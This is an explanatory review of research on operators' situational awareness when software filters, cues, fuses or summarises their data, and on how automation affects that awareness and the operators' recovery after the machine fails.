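# Situational awareness in human-machine teams: what operators understand when machines filter their data

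## How does raw data become an operator's understanding?

Situational awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. The term comes from aviation, and researchers now apply it to drivers, surgeons, air traffic controllers, power-plant crews and soldiers. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Situation Awareness* (Fang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) counted 2,860 empirical studies from 1975 to 2024, including 600 on driving, 572 on health care and medicine, and 428 on aviation.

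Operators are people who supervise or work with a machine and must act on the situation. They seldom observe that situation directly. An air traffic controller looks at a radar display, and an intensive care nurse looks at a bedside monitor. Raw data are sensor readings, images or reports that no machine has yet selected or interpreted for the operator. Many operators never work with raw data, because software selects some readings, combines them and often labels the result. Filtering includes every machine step that determines which data reach the operator and in what reduced form. To work out what an operator loses through filtering, if anything, one first needs an account of the steps between a sensor reading and a person's understanding of it.

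AI safety researchers also use "situational awareness" to mean a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, a different sense from the one used here.

### Levels, rungs and functions

The most influential definition of situational awareness comes from the human-factors engineer Mica Endsley. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) takes it from a paper she published in 1988. It has three levels. Level 1 is perception of "the elements in the environment within a volume of time and space", level 2 is comprehension of what those elements mean, and level 3 is "the projection of their status in the near future". A nurse who reads a falling blood pressure and a rising pulse has level 1 awareness. She reaches level 2 when she recognises that the two together suggest internal bleeding, and level 3 when she expects the patient to go into shock unless someone acts.

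The U.S. Army's *ADP 3-13, Information* (2023), the service's first publication devoted to information, describes four stages and the process that leads from each to the next. Data is any signal or observation from the environment, such as a radar sounding. Processing turns data into information, which the Army defines as data in context to which a receiver assigns meaning. Analysis refines information into knowledge. Judgement turns knowledge into understanding, which a commander uses to make decisions.

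The word "receiver" in that definition covers automated systems as well as people, and two receivers can assign different meanings to the same data. In the U.S. Army's example, a company commander watches an enemy platoon move into an assault position and takes it for the lead element of the main attack. The battalion commander, who has other reports from the area, takes the same move for a feint. Education, experience, culture and belief affect how a person interprets an event. A machine's interpretation depends on its programming and, in some systems, on machine learning. A message can therefore reach an operator as information whose meaning was assigned by a machine rather than a person.

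Engineers who design automation need a different breakdown, one that lists jobs a machine could do. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, proposed four such functions:

- information acquisition
- information analysis
- decision and action selection
- action implementation

A designer can make each function anything from fully manual to fully automatic, and one system may combine, for example, heavily automated acquisition with manual decisions. Information automation gathers or analyses data but leaves the choice of action to the operator, while decision automation recommends or selects the action. Parasuraman and colleagues argued that automating a function changes the operator's remaining work and can add new demands for coordination, so designers should judge each automation choice first by its effects on human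 performance.

The three schemes cover much of the same ground, but the match is loose.

| Military ladder | Endsley's level | Function a machine can take over |
|---|---|---|
| Data | None; the levels start when a person notices something | Information acquisition |
| Information, after processing | Perception | Acquisition and early analysis |
| Knowledge, after analysis | Comprehension | Information analysis |
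| Understanding, after judgement | Comprehension | Information analysis, in part |
| No separate rung | Projection | Information analysis, where it includes forecasts |
| None; understanding feeds the decision | None; awareness precedes the decision | Decision and action selection |
| None | None | Action implementation |

The schemes differ most clearly on projection. Endsley makes it a separate level, while the military ladder has no step for it and presumably includes it in understanding. The larger difference is that Endsley's levels are states of one person's mind, while the functions of Parasuraman and colleagues are tasks that a person or a machine can do. A machine can therefore complete information analysis without anyone comprehending the situation. The military ladder falls between the two, because the Army uses it to describe human thought but allows that a machine may assign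 meaning along the way.

### One aircraft, from echo to forecast

An airborne early-warning aircraft shows how the steps fit together. It has a long-range radar and a small team of operators, who build a picture of the air and sea traffic around them. *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Situation Awareness for AEW&C Operators* (Bung Tidblom and Jansson, 2021), a master's thesis written with the Swedish manufacturer Saab, describes the tools and roles on board. The figures below are illustrative.

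A radar sends out a pulse and receives echoes. An echo that returns after one millisecond has travelled about 300 kilometres there and back, so the object is about 150 kilometres away, and the direction of the beam gives its bearing. These distances and bearings are still only data. Hills, waves and flocks of birds also return echoes, and most of what the receiver picks up is of no interest to anyone.

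Software makes the first selection from the radar data. A plot extractor separates probable targets from clutter, and each probable target appears on the display as a small dot, called a plot, that shows only its position in two dimensions. Extractors commonly compare the strength of an echo with a threshold. A low threshold fills the screen with false targets, but raising it loses weak ones. Whoever sets the threshold makes this trade-off for the operator, usually long before the flight.

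A second program then estimates which plots come from the same object. If the radar sweeps past every ten seconds, an aircraft flying at 480 knots covers about 1.3 nautical miles between sweeps. The program predicts where the next plot should fall and, if one appears close enough, joins it to the earlier ones. The result is a track, an icon with an estimated position, speed and course, a trail of past positions, and a line that projects the course forward. When two aircraft cross at close range, the program may join the wrong plots, and each icon then follows the other aircraft with no visible sign of the error. In the Army's terms the track is information, but it is often the first thing the operator perceives, because software has done all the earlier processing.

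A surveillance operator on these aircraft then has to identify what is being tracked. The track alone is rarely enough, so the operator would normally look for a transponder reply, a flight plan or a match with a known air route, and check whether the speed and height suit the suspected type of aircraft. If the evidence points to a foreign reconnaissance aircraft, the operator has something like what the Army calls knowledge, and the beginning of what Endsley calls comprehension.

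It is harder to tell what the aircraft is doing there. It is flying towards a border, and it may be on a routine patrol, testing how fast the defenders respond, or there because its crew made a navigation error. The radar cannot distinguish between these explanations. To complete level 2, the operator has to judge between them using what happened on previous days, what other aircraft are doing and how tense relations are at the time. The battalion commander is in the same position with his feint.

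The display and the operator may then make different predictions. The line on the display uses only speed and course. At 480 knots, it puts the aircraft 40 nautical miles further along its present course in five minutes, which is across the border. An operator who believes the aircraft is on a routine patrol expects it to turn well short of the border, where it turned yesterday and the day before. The operator's prediction rests on a judgement of intent, so it will be better than the machine's if that judgement is right and may be dangerously worse if it is wrong.

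### Does understanding climb at all?

Critics have long objected that people do not think in the bottom-to-top order of this example. Once the operator believes she is seeing a patrol, she watches the place where it should turn and gives less attention to the rest of the screen, so she may not notice a second track in another sector for some time. Her level 3 expectation has steered her level 1 perception. Fang and colleagues note that Smith and Hancock offered a rival definition in 1995, awareness as "adaptive, externally directed consciousness", which treats perception and action as one continuous cycle. On this view, expectations direct the search for evidence, and the evidence revises the expectations. Sidney Dekker and Neville Stanton are among the critics who say that three levels oversimplify processes that run together in practice. Some of these critics also hold that awareness belongs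 to the whole system of people and equipment.

Endsley replied to her critics in 2015 that the levels are ascending grades, not the sequence of stages they had taken them for. Someone who understands the situation is better off than someone who only reads the instruments, and someone who can also project how it will develop is better off still, but nobody has to finish one level before starting the next. In her account, people alternate between data-driven search, in which they notice a striking cue that may change their goals, and goal-driven search, in which they look for information guided by their goals and expectations. They can comprehend a situation with some of the facts missing because a mental model, a stored understanding of how such situations usually go, fills the gaps with default values.

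This seems a fair answer to the objection about order, but if expectations fill gaps in perception, a machine that shapes what an operator expects will also shape what she notices, even when it leaves every reading on the display unchanged. It also becomes difficult to say at which level a given error began. The operator who missed the second track failed to perceive it because of something she had already concluded.

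### How researchers measure awareness

Awareness is a state of mind, so researchers have to measure it indirectly. *Measuring Situation Awareness*, a 2026 review of 14 systematic reviews that together cover more than 477 primary studies, lists 38 separate tools for doing this.

The best-tested measure of situation awareness is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). Researchers freeze a simulation at moments the participant cannot predict, blank the displays and ask questions about the situation at that moment. A radar operator might have to say how many tracks in her sector are unidentified (perception), which of them is behaving like a threat (comprehension) and which will reach the border first (projection). The researchers then score her answers against the true state of the simulation.

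In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), researchers ask operators questions one at a time while the task continues and the displays stay on. They record the speed and accuracy of each answer. They reason that an operator who knows at once where to find a fact is aware in a useful sense, even if she does not have it in memory. But participants may put off a question until they are ready, which tends to be when their workload drops, so the method can miss the busiest moments.

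Endsley (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, compared SAGAT and SPAM on sensitivity, the share of studies in which a measure detected a difference that theory predicted. SAGAT's sensitivity was 94% in the 64 studies that used it as she intended and 85.5% across all 152, while SPAM's was 64%. She also found that the questions worsened performance or workload in six of 15 SPAM studies and in none of 11 SAGAT studies.

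These figures favour SAGAT, but they come from its inventor, Endsley. *Measuring Situation Awareness* notes that all the evidence it found for the technique's validity comes from Endsley's own reviews, though those reviews draw on more than 200 studies by many different research groups. The questions may also change the awareness they are meant to measure, since someone asked about a border may start to think about it. Evidence that the freezes leave performance intact does not rule this out. Scores also depend on the quality of the questions, which experts choose by judgement for each new task.

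Self-ratings are easier to collect. After a session, participants fill in a scale such as the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, which asks how well they understood what was going on. Most studies comparing these ratings with SAGAT scores have found no significant correlation. The ratings appear to follow confidence and workload, and people whose session went well rate their awareness higher. The problem lies in self-rating itself as much as in the design of the scales, because an operator who never noticed a track has no reason to lower her rating for missing it.

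Other researchers infer awareness from behaviour. In medicine, a trained observer often scores what a surgeon or anaesthetist does. Eye-tracking shows where a person looks, but it gives evidence only about perception, and a person can look at a track without taking it in. Of ten studies that compared eye movements with SAGAT or a variant, four found a significant correlation for at least one eye measure. The crudest method infers awareness from performance, assuming that an operator who did the task well must have understood it. *Measuring Situation Awareness* calls the assumption of a direct causal link between awareness and performance erroneous. A measure that infers awareness from performance also cannot test whether awareness improves performance.

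### How well awareness predicts performance

The most recent synthesis is *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis in the journal *Ergonomics*. It combines 265 effect sizes from 87 studies from 2000 to 2024, and relates awareness to seven possible influences and one outcome, task performance. Awareness was "moderately positively associated" with performance. Among the influences, the type of task had the strongest association with awareness, so a result from a cockpit may not hold in a hospital ward.

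Bakdash and five co-authors (2021) collected 678 effects from 77 papers and found a mean correlation of 0.26 between situational awareness and performance, which means that awareness scores account for about 7% of the variation in performance. The plausible range for individual effects ran from −0.15 to 0.60, so the link may be strong in some settings and absent or even reversed in others. They called the validity of awareness measures for performance weak on average, and warned that an intervention that improves awareness may not meaningfully improve performance.

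Some published figures are higher, partly because of how the averages were calculated. Endsley reported mean correlations of about 0.46 for SAGAT and 0.41 for SPAM. In *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) re-examined 38 of the papers she had used and found that her averages included only effects that had reached or approached statistical significance. This excluded 124 of the 241 effects in those papers. Including all of them lowered the overall mean from 0.46 to 0.29.

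She had also given a paper full marks for predictiveness if at least one of its effects was significant. The typical paper in the set had 24 participants and reported three effects. If the true correlation is 0.29, a single test on 24 people has a 41% chance of reaching significance. If the three tests are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.41)³, or about 79%. A paper could therefore easily earn the top score when the link was modest. The same caution applies to the 47 studies that the National Academies cite from Endsley's work as evidence that awareness predicts performance, because a count of successes doesn't show how strong the link is or how many tests failed to find one.

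The critique looks sound, and the lower figures deserve more trust than the higher ones. Some of the remaining disagreement is about wording. Bakdash and colleagues describe 0.29 as a medium effect, while 0.26 counted as weak in the larger analysis a year later, and the "moderate" association of 2026 may not be far from either. Noisy measures would also lower a correlation, and there is little evidence that SAGAT gives consistent scores. In one study of nursing students, its internal consistency ranged from 0.37 to 0.72, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. The true link could be somewhat stronger than 0.26, though nobody has shown that it is.

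The radar example suggests that understanding and performance should be only modestly linked. An operator can read the situation correctly and still be too late to act, or choose badly. She can also do well with very little understanding if the track is right and the software has identified the aircraft correctly. Good results from a human-machine team are therefore weak evidence that the operator understands the situation, especially when the machine is working well.

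## What does an operator lose when a machine filters the data?

The plot extractor and the tracking program on the early-warning aircraft both filter data. A machine can filter data by highlighting some items, ranking them, hiding those that score below a threshold, fusing readings from several sensors into one symbol, or summarising the data in words. Most working systems combine several of these operations, which differ in what they remove and in whether the operator can notice the loss.

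### Highlighting and ranking

A program that highlights data draws a box or an arrow and leaves the rest on the screen, so the operator can still look elsewhere. But she often does not learn the program's confidence level. She also often cannot tell whether the program found nothing in an unmarked area or could not assess it. A marker can also cover part of the object it marks, such as the features that show whether a tank is friendly.

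The larger effect is on attention. In *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998) asked 16 people, half of them Army personnel, to search for tanks, soldiers and land mines in hilly terrain shown on the walls of a room. An arrow pointed towards every tank and half of the mines, but never towards a soldier. On a tenth of the trials, a nuclear device also lay within 15 degrees of a tank or a soldier. No arrow pointed to the device, but the researchers made it stand out more than the other targets and told participants that reporting it took precedence.

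Participants found cued mines much faster than uncued ones, with about the same accuracy. They found the nuclear device on 72% of trials when it lay near an uncued soldier, but on only 53% when it lay near a cued tank. The device was in plain view in both cases, and the cueing arrows pointed at real targets.

Part of the 19-point gap may reflect how early people stopped looking, because participants could report only one object per trial. Anyone who followed the arrow to the tank and reported it had ended the search. When participants did find the device near a tank, they found it slightly sooner than they usually found tanks, which suggests that whichever object they noticed first ended the trial. Tanks and soldiers also look different, so cueing was not the only thing that changed. But operators on a real watch also stop looking once they have found something, so stopping early seems to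 be a real drawback of cueing. In her doctoral dissertation, *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, Yeh (2000) again found that cues drew attention away from unexpected targets, and that the size of the effect depended on how reliable the cues were.

Ranking also keeps every item, but it drops the differences between their scores. The list looks the same whether the top two contacts score 0.95 and 0.94 or 0.95 and 0.40. Ranking usually drops the order of arrival as well, so three reports that came from one place within a minute can end up far apart in the list. The operator can see that the list continues below the point where she stops reading, but not which contacts would have come first under a different criterion. If she always stops at the twentieth contact, the ranking effectively hides the rest from her.

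Dimming less important data instead of removing it can work well. In *Heuristic automation for decluttering tactical displays*, St. John, Smallman and colleagues (2005) had 27 experienced U.S. Navy users monitor a crowded airspace in a simulated air-defence task. An algorithm continually assessed how threatening each aircraft was and dimmed the symbols of the less threatening ones. Dimming improved the timeliness of responses to threats by 25%, and helped most with threats towards the edges of the display. It had very little effect on which aircraft the users judged to be threats. The users distrusted the algorithm's assessments enough to spot-check them, which they could do because dimmed aircraft remained visible.

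### Hiding below a threshold

Spot-checking becomes much harder when the program removes the low-scoring items altogether. An empty patch of screen may mean that the area is empty, or that the program gave a low score to whatever is there. Hiding items also removes context. One fishing boat drifting off its usual course does not matter, but eleven doing so in the same hour may matter, and a filter that scores boats one at a time will drop all eleven.

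In an invented example, sensors pick up 10,000 contacts a day, of which 20 are threats. The filter passes 95% of the threats and 2% of everything else, so the operator sees 19 threats and about 200 harmless contacts. Threats make up 8.7% of what she sees, compared with 0.2% before filtering. The remaining threat is hidden among about 9,780 harmless contacts. If she checked 100 hidden contacts at random each day, she would have about a 1% chance of finding that day's missed threat. Over a year, she would expect to find three or four of the 365 threats that the filter hides.

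She would also learn little from her checks about whether the filter is working. Suppose it deteriorates and passes only half of the threats. It now hides ten a day, but if she checked 100 hidden items at random each day, she would still find none of those threats on about 90% of days. She would see about 210 items on the screen instead of 219, which is well within normal daily variation. Unless she keeps count of confirmed threats, she may discover the problem only after a missed threat causes harm.

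An operator may also take the absence of a warning as evidence that nothing is there. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, tested this in four experiments with 152 participants who had no medical expertise. Each participant judged 300 mammograms, 30 of which contained a cancer inserted by the researchers. A simulated detection program flagged 20 of the 30 cancers and wrongly flagged 90 of the 270 clean images. In two experiments it displayed no message on unflagged images, and in the other two it displayed a message that cancer was absent or not likely.

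Overall, participants missed more cancers in images that the program had not flagged, and the difference was greater when the program displayed an explicit negative message. One experiment found the opposite, and Patterson and Kunar could not explain why. Some of this behaviour is reasonable, because a flagged image had an 18% chance of containing a cancer and an unflagged one about 5%. Anyone who had noticed these odds should have wanted more evidence before reporting a cancer in an unflagged image. But this also makes people less likely to catch cancers that the program misses.

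Patterson and Kunar did not include a condition without the program, so their experiments cannot show whether participants would have done better alone. In earlier studies they cite that did make this comparison, people missed more cancers when the program failed to mark them than when they had no program. The timing of the markers also seems to matter. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, found that people missed fewer cancers overall, with no increase in false alarms, if they searched each image before the program's markers appeared.

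### Fusing sensors into one symbol

Fusing sensor data can make a position estimate more accurate while removing the evidence that the estimate is wrong. Suppose two sensors measure the distance to a ship, each with a standard error of 0.1 km. A common method weights each reading by the inverse of its squared standard error, which gives a simple average here because the errors are equal. The standard error of the average is 0.1/√2, or about 0.07 km. If the sensors read 10.2 and 10.3 km, the operator gets a better estimate than from either sensor alone.

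Now suppose the sensors read 10.0 and 10.6 km. The symbol appears at 10.3 km, and the formula still gives an error of 0.07 km, because it uses only the known error of each sensor and ignores the distance between the readings. That distance, 0.6 km, is more than four times the standard error of the difference between two such readings (about 0.14 km), so chance is unlikely to explain it. There may be two ships, or one sensor may be faulty. One reading may also be old, since a ship at 20 knots covers 0.6 km in about a minute.

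An operator who saw both readings could at least tell that something was wrong. The single symbol shows neither the disagreement nor the age of either reading, and its stated error is smaller than that of either sensor. Designers can add a test that keeps two readings separate if they differ by more than a set threshold. If the threshold is too strict, one ship appears as two, and if it is too loose, two ships appear as one.

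### Summarising in words

A written summary can do all of this in one sentence. The sentence "Activity in the northern sector was normal, apart from one unidentified aircraft near the border" picks out one contact, drops the others, merges whatever sources contributed and replaces times and counts with the word "normal". The operator knows that the summary leaves things out, but she cannot tell where, because the sentence reads as complete. She also cannot tell whether the sources disagreed about the aircraft.

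Summaries can also contain false statements. *LLM or Human?* (2026) notes that researchers have documented factual errors, vagueness and overgeneralisation in research summaries written by large language models. An overgeneralised summary omits the conditions under which a finding held, and an operator who has not read the source would have no reason to suspect that those conditions existed.

Experiments on operators or analysts who act on machine-written summaries seem to be scarce. Recent studies tend to have people grade the summaries rather than act on them. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), ten specialists assessed summaries of the medical literature on ten questions, some written by experts and others by three language models. Their numerical scores for the models and the experts differed only slightly. In their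 written comments, the specialists were more critical and said that the machine summaries often lacked clinical relevance and depth of interpretation.

The researchers generated those summaries in early 2025, and newer models may well do better. The mismatch between scores and comments is still a reason to be cautious about people's ratings of summaries. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) suggests that ratings can mislead because people who give one overall preference may reward fluent writing even when the summary covers too little. The headache specialists could also draw on their own knowledge of the field, whereas an operator who reads a summary of last night's sensor data may know nothing else about that data.

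### Why people may understand more from less

A result from information theory, the data-processing inequality, sets a limit on all five operations. Let W be the state of the world, X the raw data and Y a summary that a machine computes from X. The mutual information I(W;X) measures, in bits, how much X reduces uncertainty about W. If the machine has no other source of information about the world, the summary cannot tell more about W than the data does:

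I(W;Y) ≤ I(W;X)

The proof is short. There are two ways to add up what X and Y together tell about W, one starting with X and the other with Y:

I(W;X) + I(W;Y|X) = I(W;Y) + I(W;X|Y)

The term I(W;Y|X) is the information about the world W that the summary Y adds for someone who already has all the data X. It is zero because Y depends on W only through X. The loss is therefore I(W;X|Y), the information about the world that someone could still get from the raw data after reading the summary, and it is never negative.

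The loss can be zero, though. If someone tosses a coin 100 times to find out how biased it is, the number of heads is as informative as the full sequence. But if someone swapped the coin halfway through, the total would not show the change, which the sequence might reveal. Similarly, a filter that keeps everything relevant to whether an aircraft is a threat may discard evidence that a sensor is failing. Designers have to choose the question in advance, and operators may later need to answer a different one.

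The inequality also compares the raw data with the summary, not what a person takes in from each. Let Z₁ be what the operator learns in a day from the raw data X, and Z₂ what she learns from the summary Y. Z₁ can contain no more information about the world than X does, and Z₂ no more than Y. These limits don't determine which of Z₁ and Z₂ contains more information, because she may absorb only a small part of X and nearly all of Y.

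Suppose the operator with 10,000 contacts has time to examine 300 a day. If she picks them at random from the raw data, they will include 0.6 threats on average. With the filter, she can examine all 219 items on her screen, including 19 threats, and still have time to check 81 of the contacts it hid. A skilled operator would choose better than at random, but she would have to choose extremely well to find 19 threats without the filter. The inequality is therefore no reason for her to avoid filtering, since she could never have used most of what the filter removed. It also doesn't limit what she can learn when the machine uses data outside X.

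### What operators miss without a filter

Medicine provides direct evidence of how much people miss in raw data. A patient can swallow a capsule camera that records about eight hours of video of the small bowel, or around 50,000 images, which a doctor then searches for lesions. *Improved Efficiency and Lesion Detection in Small Bowel Capsule Endoscopy* (Miyazono, Umeno and colleagues, 2026) compares reading with and without a program that draws boxes around suspected lesions. Two experienced endoscopists read each of 249 examinations, one with the boxes and the other without.

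Readers missed 13.6% of 1,550 lesions when working unaided and 1.2% when using the boxes. Their average reading time fell from 17.9 to 13.7 minutes. Detection improved most for angioectasia, small clusters of widened blood vessels, rising from 61% to 97%. The researchers had set the program's threshold low to avoid missing lesions. It drew an average of 1,470 boxes per examination, and 63% of all boxes contained no confirmed lesion.

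Both miss rates are probably too low. The list of true lesions came from the same two readings, with a third doctor settling disagreements, so a lesion that both readers missed was not counted. The readers with boxes watched the whole video but reported no lesions outside the boxes. The program may have boxed almost every lesion, or the readers, with so many boxes to inspect, may have largely stopped searching the rest of the image, as the experiment by Yeh and colleagues would suggest. If so, the operator is no longer an independent check on the program, even though the program left every frame intact.

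Other figures from radiology are similar. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, published in 2026, covered 3,902 emergency examinations, of which 176 showed bleeding inside the skull. The algorithms flagged 24 bleeds that the first radiologist had missed. Patterson and Kunar cite estimates that radiologists miss 20–40% of breast cancers at initial screening.

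These figures show that people miss a great deal without help, but not that overload is the reason. Rarity also contributes, because people miss rare targets disproportionately often, partly because they stop searching sooner when they seldom find anything. Patterson and Kunar cite evidence that this happens to expert mammographers too. Filtering might help with both overload and rarity. In the example of 10,000 contacts, it reduces the number of items and raises the share of threats from one in 500 to about one in 12. The case that overload is a problem in military operations rests more on judgement. The National Academies committee considered high volumes of data a serious challenge to situational awareness in operations that combine land, sea, air and other forces, and called for displays tailored to each role.

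An unaided operator does not know what she has missed either. *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful* reviewed evidence in 2017 that people have a poor memory for which parts of an image they have already searched, so she may believe that she has covered the whole screen when she has not. But two people tend to miss different things, so a second reader helps. In the study of bleeding inside the skull, the second radiologist found 16 of the 24 bleeds that the first had missed. If a filter with a fixed threshold hides a contact, a second operator looking at the same filtered screen cannot find it.

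## At which stage does automation begin to cost operators their awareness?

A filter takes data away from the operator, but automation can also weaken her grasp of data still on her screen, because she no longer does anything with them. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. Someone who takes over a task after watching a machine do it is often slower, or makes more mistakes, than someone who was doing it all along. Return-to-manual performance is how well an operator does the task once the machine has failed.

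In the best-known experiment on the problem, Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people a navigation task and an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to reach a decision, and varied how much control people kept over the task. When the expert system failed, low situational awareness was associated with slower decisions, and how much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. The association does not prove that the loss of awareness caused the delay, since automating more of the task may have produced both.

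Endsley and Kiris proposed several causes for the loss of awareness. Operators may simply monitor less. A radar operator whose software has labelled every track correctly for six hours has some reason to check fewer labels, and she will then be slower to catch a wrong one. She may also process information passively, reading the label "routine patrol" instead of working it out from the aircraft's height, speed and past behaviour. Automation also changes the feedback operators get. A pilot flying by hand feels the controls grow heavy, but an autopilot can compensate without any sign in the cockpit. Operators may lose manual skill as well, though that probably takes longer than most experiments last.

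Endsley and Kiris concluded that the shift from active to passive processing was the most likely cause of the lost awareness. If they are right, the loss should begin as soon as a machine takes over interpretation. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke similarly argue in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* that when AI replaces a person's analysis, the decision-maker risks becoming a passive supervisor who reflects and learns less. But the main attempt to combine the experiments placed the greatest danger later, when the machine starts to choose what to do.

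### Eighteen experiments combined

The lumberjack effect is the prediction that a higher degree of automation (DOA), in which the machine does more of the work, improves performance and lowers workload while the machine works, but leaves the operator with less awareness and worse performance when it fails. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, describes this pattern with a saying about trees: the higher they are, the harder they fall. Wickens and Onnasch had tested the prediction with two colleagues in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments.

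They first had to rank very different machines. Within each experiment, they placed one condition above another if the machine did more within the same function, also took over a later function such as choosing an action, or both. Manual work ranked lowest. They could not have used these rules to rank a machine that does a lot of analysis against one that does a little analysis and a little deciding, but none of the 18 experiments compared two such machines.

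They then ranked the conditions again by outcome, for example from the worst awareness to the best. Two conditions tied unless the difference between them was statistically significant, because few of the original papers reported effect sizes.

Kendall's tau measures how well two such rankings agree. Take every possible pair of conditions in an experiment. Let C be the number of pairs in which the condition with more automation also ranks higher on the outcome, and D the number in which it ranks lower. Let N₁ be the number of pairs that differ in automation and N₂ the number that differ in outcome. Then

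τ = (C − D) / √(N₁N₂)

Tau (τ) runs from −1, when every increase in automation goes with a worse outcome, to 1, when every increase goes with a better one. Suppose an experiment compares three degrees of automation, and awareness is best at the lowest and equal at the other two. Awareness is worse with more automation in two of the three pairs and tied in the third, so τ = −2/√(3 × 2), or −.82. Tau records only the order of the outcomes, so it has the same value whether operators take one second or one minute longer to recover, as long as the difference is significant.

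The meta-analysis calculated tau for each experiment and averaged the values, giving each experiment equal weight.

| Outcome | Experiments | Mean tau | Reported one-tailed p | Direction in single experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | .509 | .0005 | 12 up, 1 down, 3 no effect |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −.337 | .031 | 1 up, 5 down, 3 none or almost none |
| Situational awareness | 11 | −.294 | .049 | 2 up, 5 down, 4 no effect |
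| Subjective workload | 12 | −.242 | .056 | 2 up, 6 down, 4 no effect |

There is strong evidence that automation improves routine performance, but the evidence that it reduces awareness is much weaker. The p-value would be about .10 in a two-tailed test, which allows for a change in either direction, rather than a one-tailed test, which checks only for a fall in awareness. Even the one-tailed p-value is just above .05 when recalculated from the 11 reported correlations. One of the 11 experiments, still unpublished at the time, had a tau of −1. Without it, the mean correlation shrinks to −.22 and is no longer close to significant.

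The zeros are also hard to interpret. Every non-significant difference counted as a tie, so a real loss of awareness in a small experiment could easily appear as no effect. The true average might therefore be worse than −.294, or the losses might occur only in certain tasks. The experiment by Endsley and Kiris has one of the strongest results in the set, with a tau of −.837 for both awareness and return-to-manual performance.

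Another problem is that awareness was assessed in different ways. Some experiments used direct measures such as SAGAT, and others used self-rating scales. The meta-analysis also accepted indirect evidence, such as an operator's failure to respond when the machine gave no warning, or her decision to follow its wrong advice. These errors are also failures of performance, so counting them makes awareness and performance more likely to appear to fall together. The 2014 team advised caution about the link with awareness because so few experiments had measured it.

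### The boundary between analysis and choice

The same team then looked for what strengthened the trade-off. Participants' expertise, the number of simultaneous tasks and the design of the display made no detectable difference. The trade-off was stronger in the six experiments that compared information automation with decision automation. In these six, the correlation between degree of automation and routine performance rose from .51 to .68, and the correlation with return-to-manual performance went from −.34 to −.90.

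The team concluded that operators become much more vulnerable when automation moves from analysing information to selecting actions. It draws on the generation effect to explain this, the finding that people remember material better if they produced it themselves than if they only read it. An operator who has to choose an action must first think through the situation, even if a machine has already analysed it. This could reconcile the boundary with the theory of passive processing, because choosing would keep her active.

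The account is plausible, but the very strong correlation of −.90 rests on little evidence. Only two of the six experiments had measured return-to-manual performance, with values of −.816 and −1. The same three researchers, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, ran both, and two of them also worked on the meta-analysis. Two results from one group are limited support for a general design rule, though this is no reason to distrust either experiment.

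The boundary also comes from performance data, and the meta-analysis gives no separate figure for awareness in these six experiments. Of the three that measured awareness, one found a loss (−.707) and two found no effect, an average of about −.24. That is slightly weaker than the −.294 for all 11 experiments. These results show no sign that awareness falls faster once a machine begins to choose.

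One of the experiments in which awareness rose is more direct evidence against the boundary. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber tested many ways of dividing a dynamic control task between a person and a computer. Awareness was higher when the computer selected among the options. Recovery after a failure was worse when the computer had taken over carrying out the actions, a later stage than selection.

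Other work fits the boundary better, though it concerns performance rather than awareness. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) describes a weapon-release experiment in which a computer located and identified targets. Pilots responded faster to a monitoring task when they kept the final decision to release the weapon than under full automation. Hall (2023) tested computerised procedures for nuclear operations and found some performance benefits when the procedures displayed plant indicators but had no built-in controls. The results only partly supported her predictions.

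Even if the boundary is real, automation's harms begin before it and grow faster beyond it. The 2014 team found no degree of automation below which operators gain the benefits without any risk to their performance when they return to manual control. It also doubted simple rules such as the earlier advice to prefer medium levels. It recommended keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions when recovery from failure is a serious concern, but expected some risk to remain even then.

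### Do the results hold for professionals?

Students were the participants in 14 of the 18 experiments. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study automation in nuclear control rooms, think this undermines the whole analysis. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they examined the other four experiments separately and found little evidence that the degree of automation predicted anything. Three of those four measured awareness, and all three had a tau of zero. The eight student experiments that measured it had an average tau of −.40.

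The contrast partly depends on who counts as an expert. In one of the three studies, the participants were military personnel new to the task, and in another they worked on an imagined future system. Only the third, with air traffic controllers, tested awareness in people doing work close to their own job.

Jamieson and Skraaning also give reasons why laboratory results might not transfer to complex plants. They argue that such plants differ in kind from simple systems and behave in essentially unpredictable ways. A plant also has no single degree of automation, because dozens of controllers, interlocks and protective devices act at different times. They cite a report for the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration in which several airlines dropped their rigid definitions of automation levels after finding that pilots combine autopilot, autothrottle and other features in ways that cannot be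 ranked from low to high.

Jamieson and Skraaning's talk *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018) describes the same difficulty with their own data. They tried to classify six realistic nuclear scenarios by counting and timing the activity of each automatic device. Depending on the formula, they could justify almost any ranking of the scenarios. In another study, automation took a simulated plant from cold start-up to half power, and operators stepped in when systems failed. The researchers expected this to put operators out of the loop. They screened the data and found 17 probable cases of this, but after experts examined the cases, the researchers reported that they had not found the expected decline in performance.

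Two controlled experiments tested computerised procedures, which guide operators through the steps for running or checking plant equipment and can carry out some of them. In the first, more automation made routine work more efficient but had no effect on awareness, workload or performance after a failure. This experiment provides little evidence about professionals, because most of the participants were engineers rather than licensed operators, they worked alone instead of in crews, and they did not have to use the computerised procedures.

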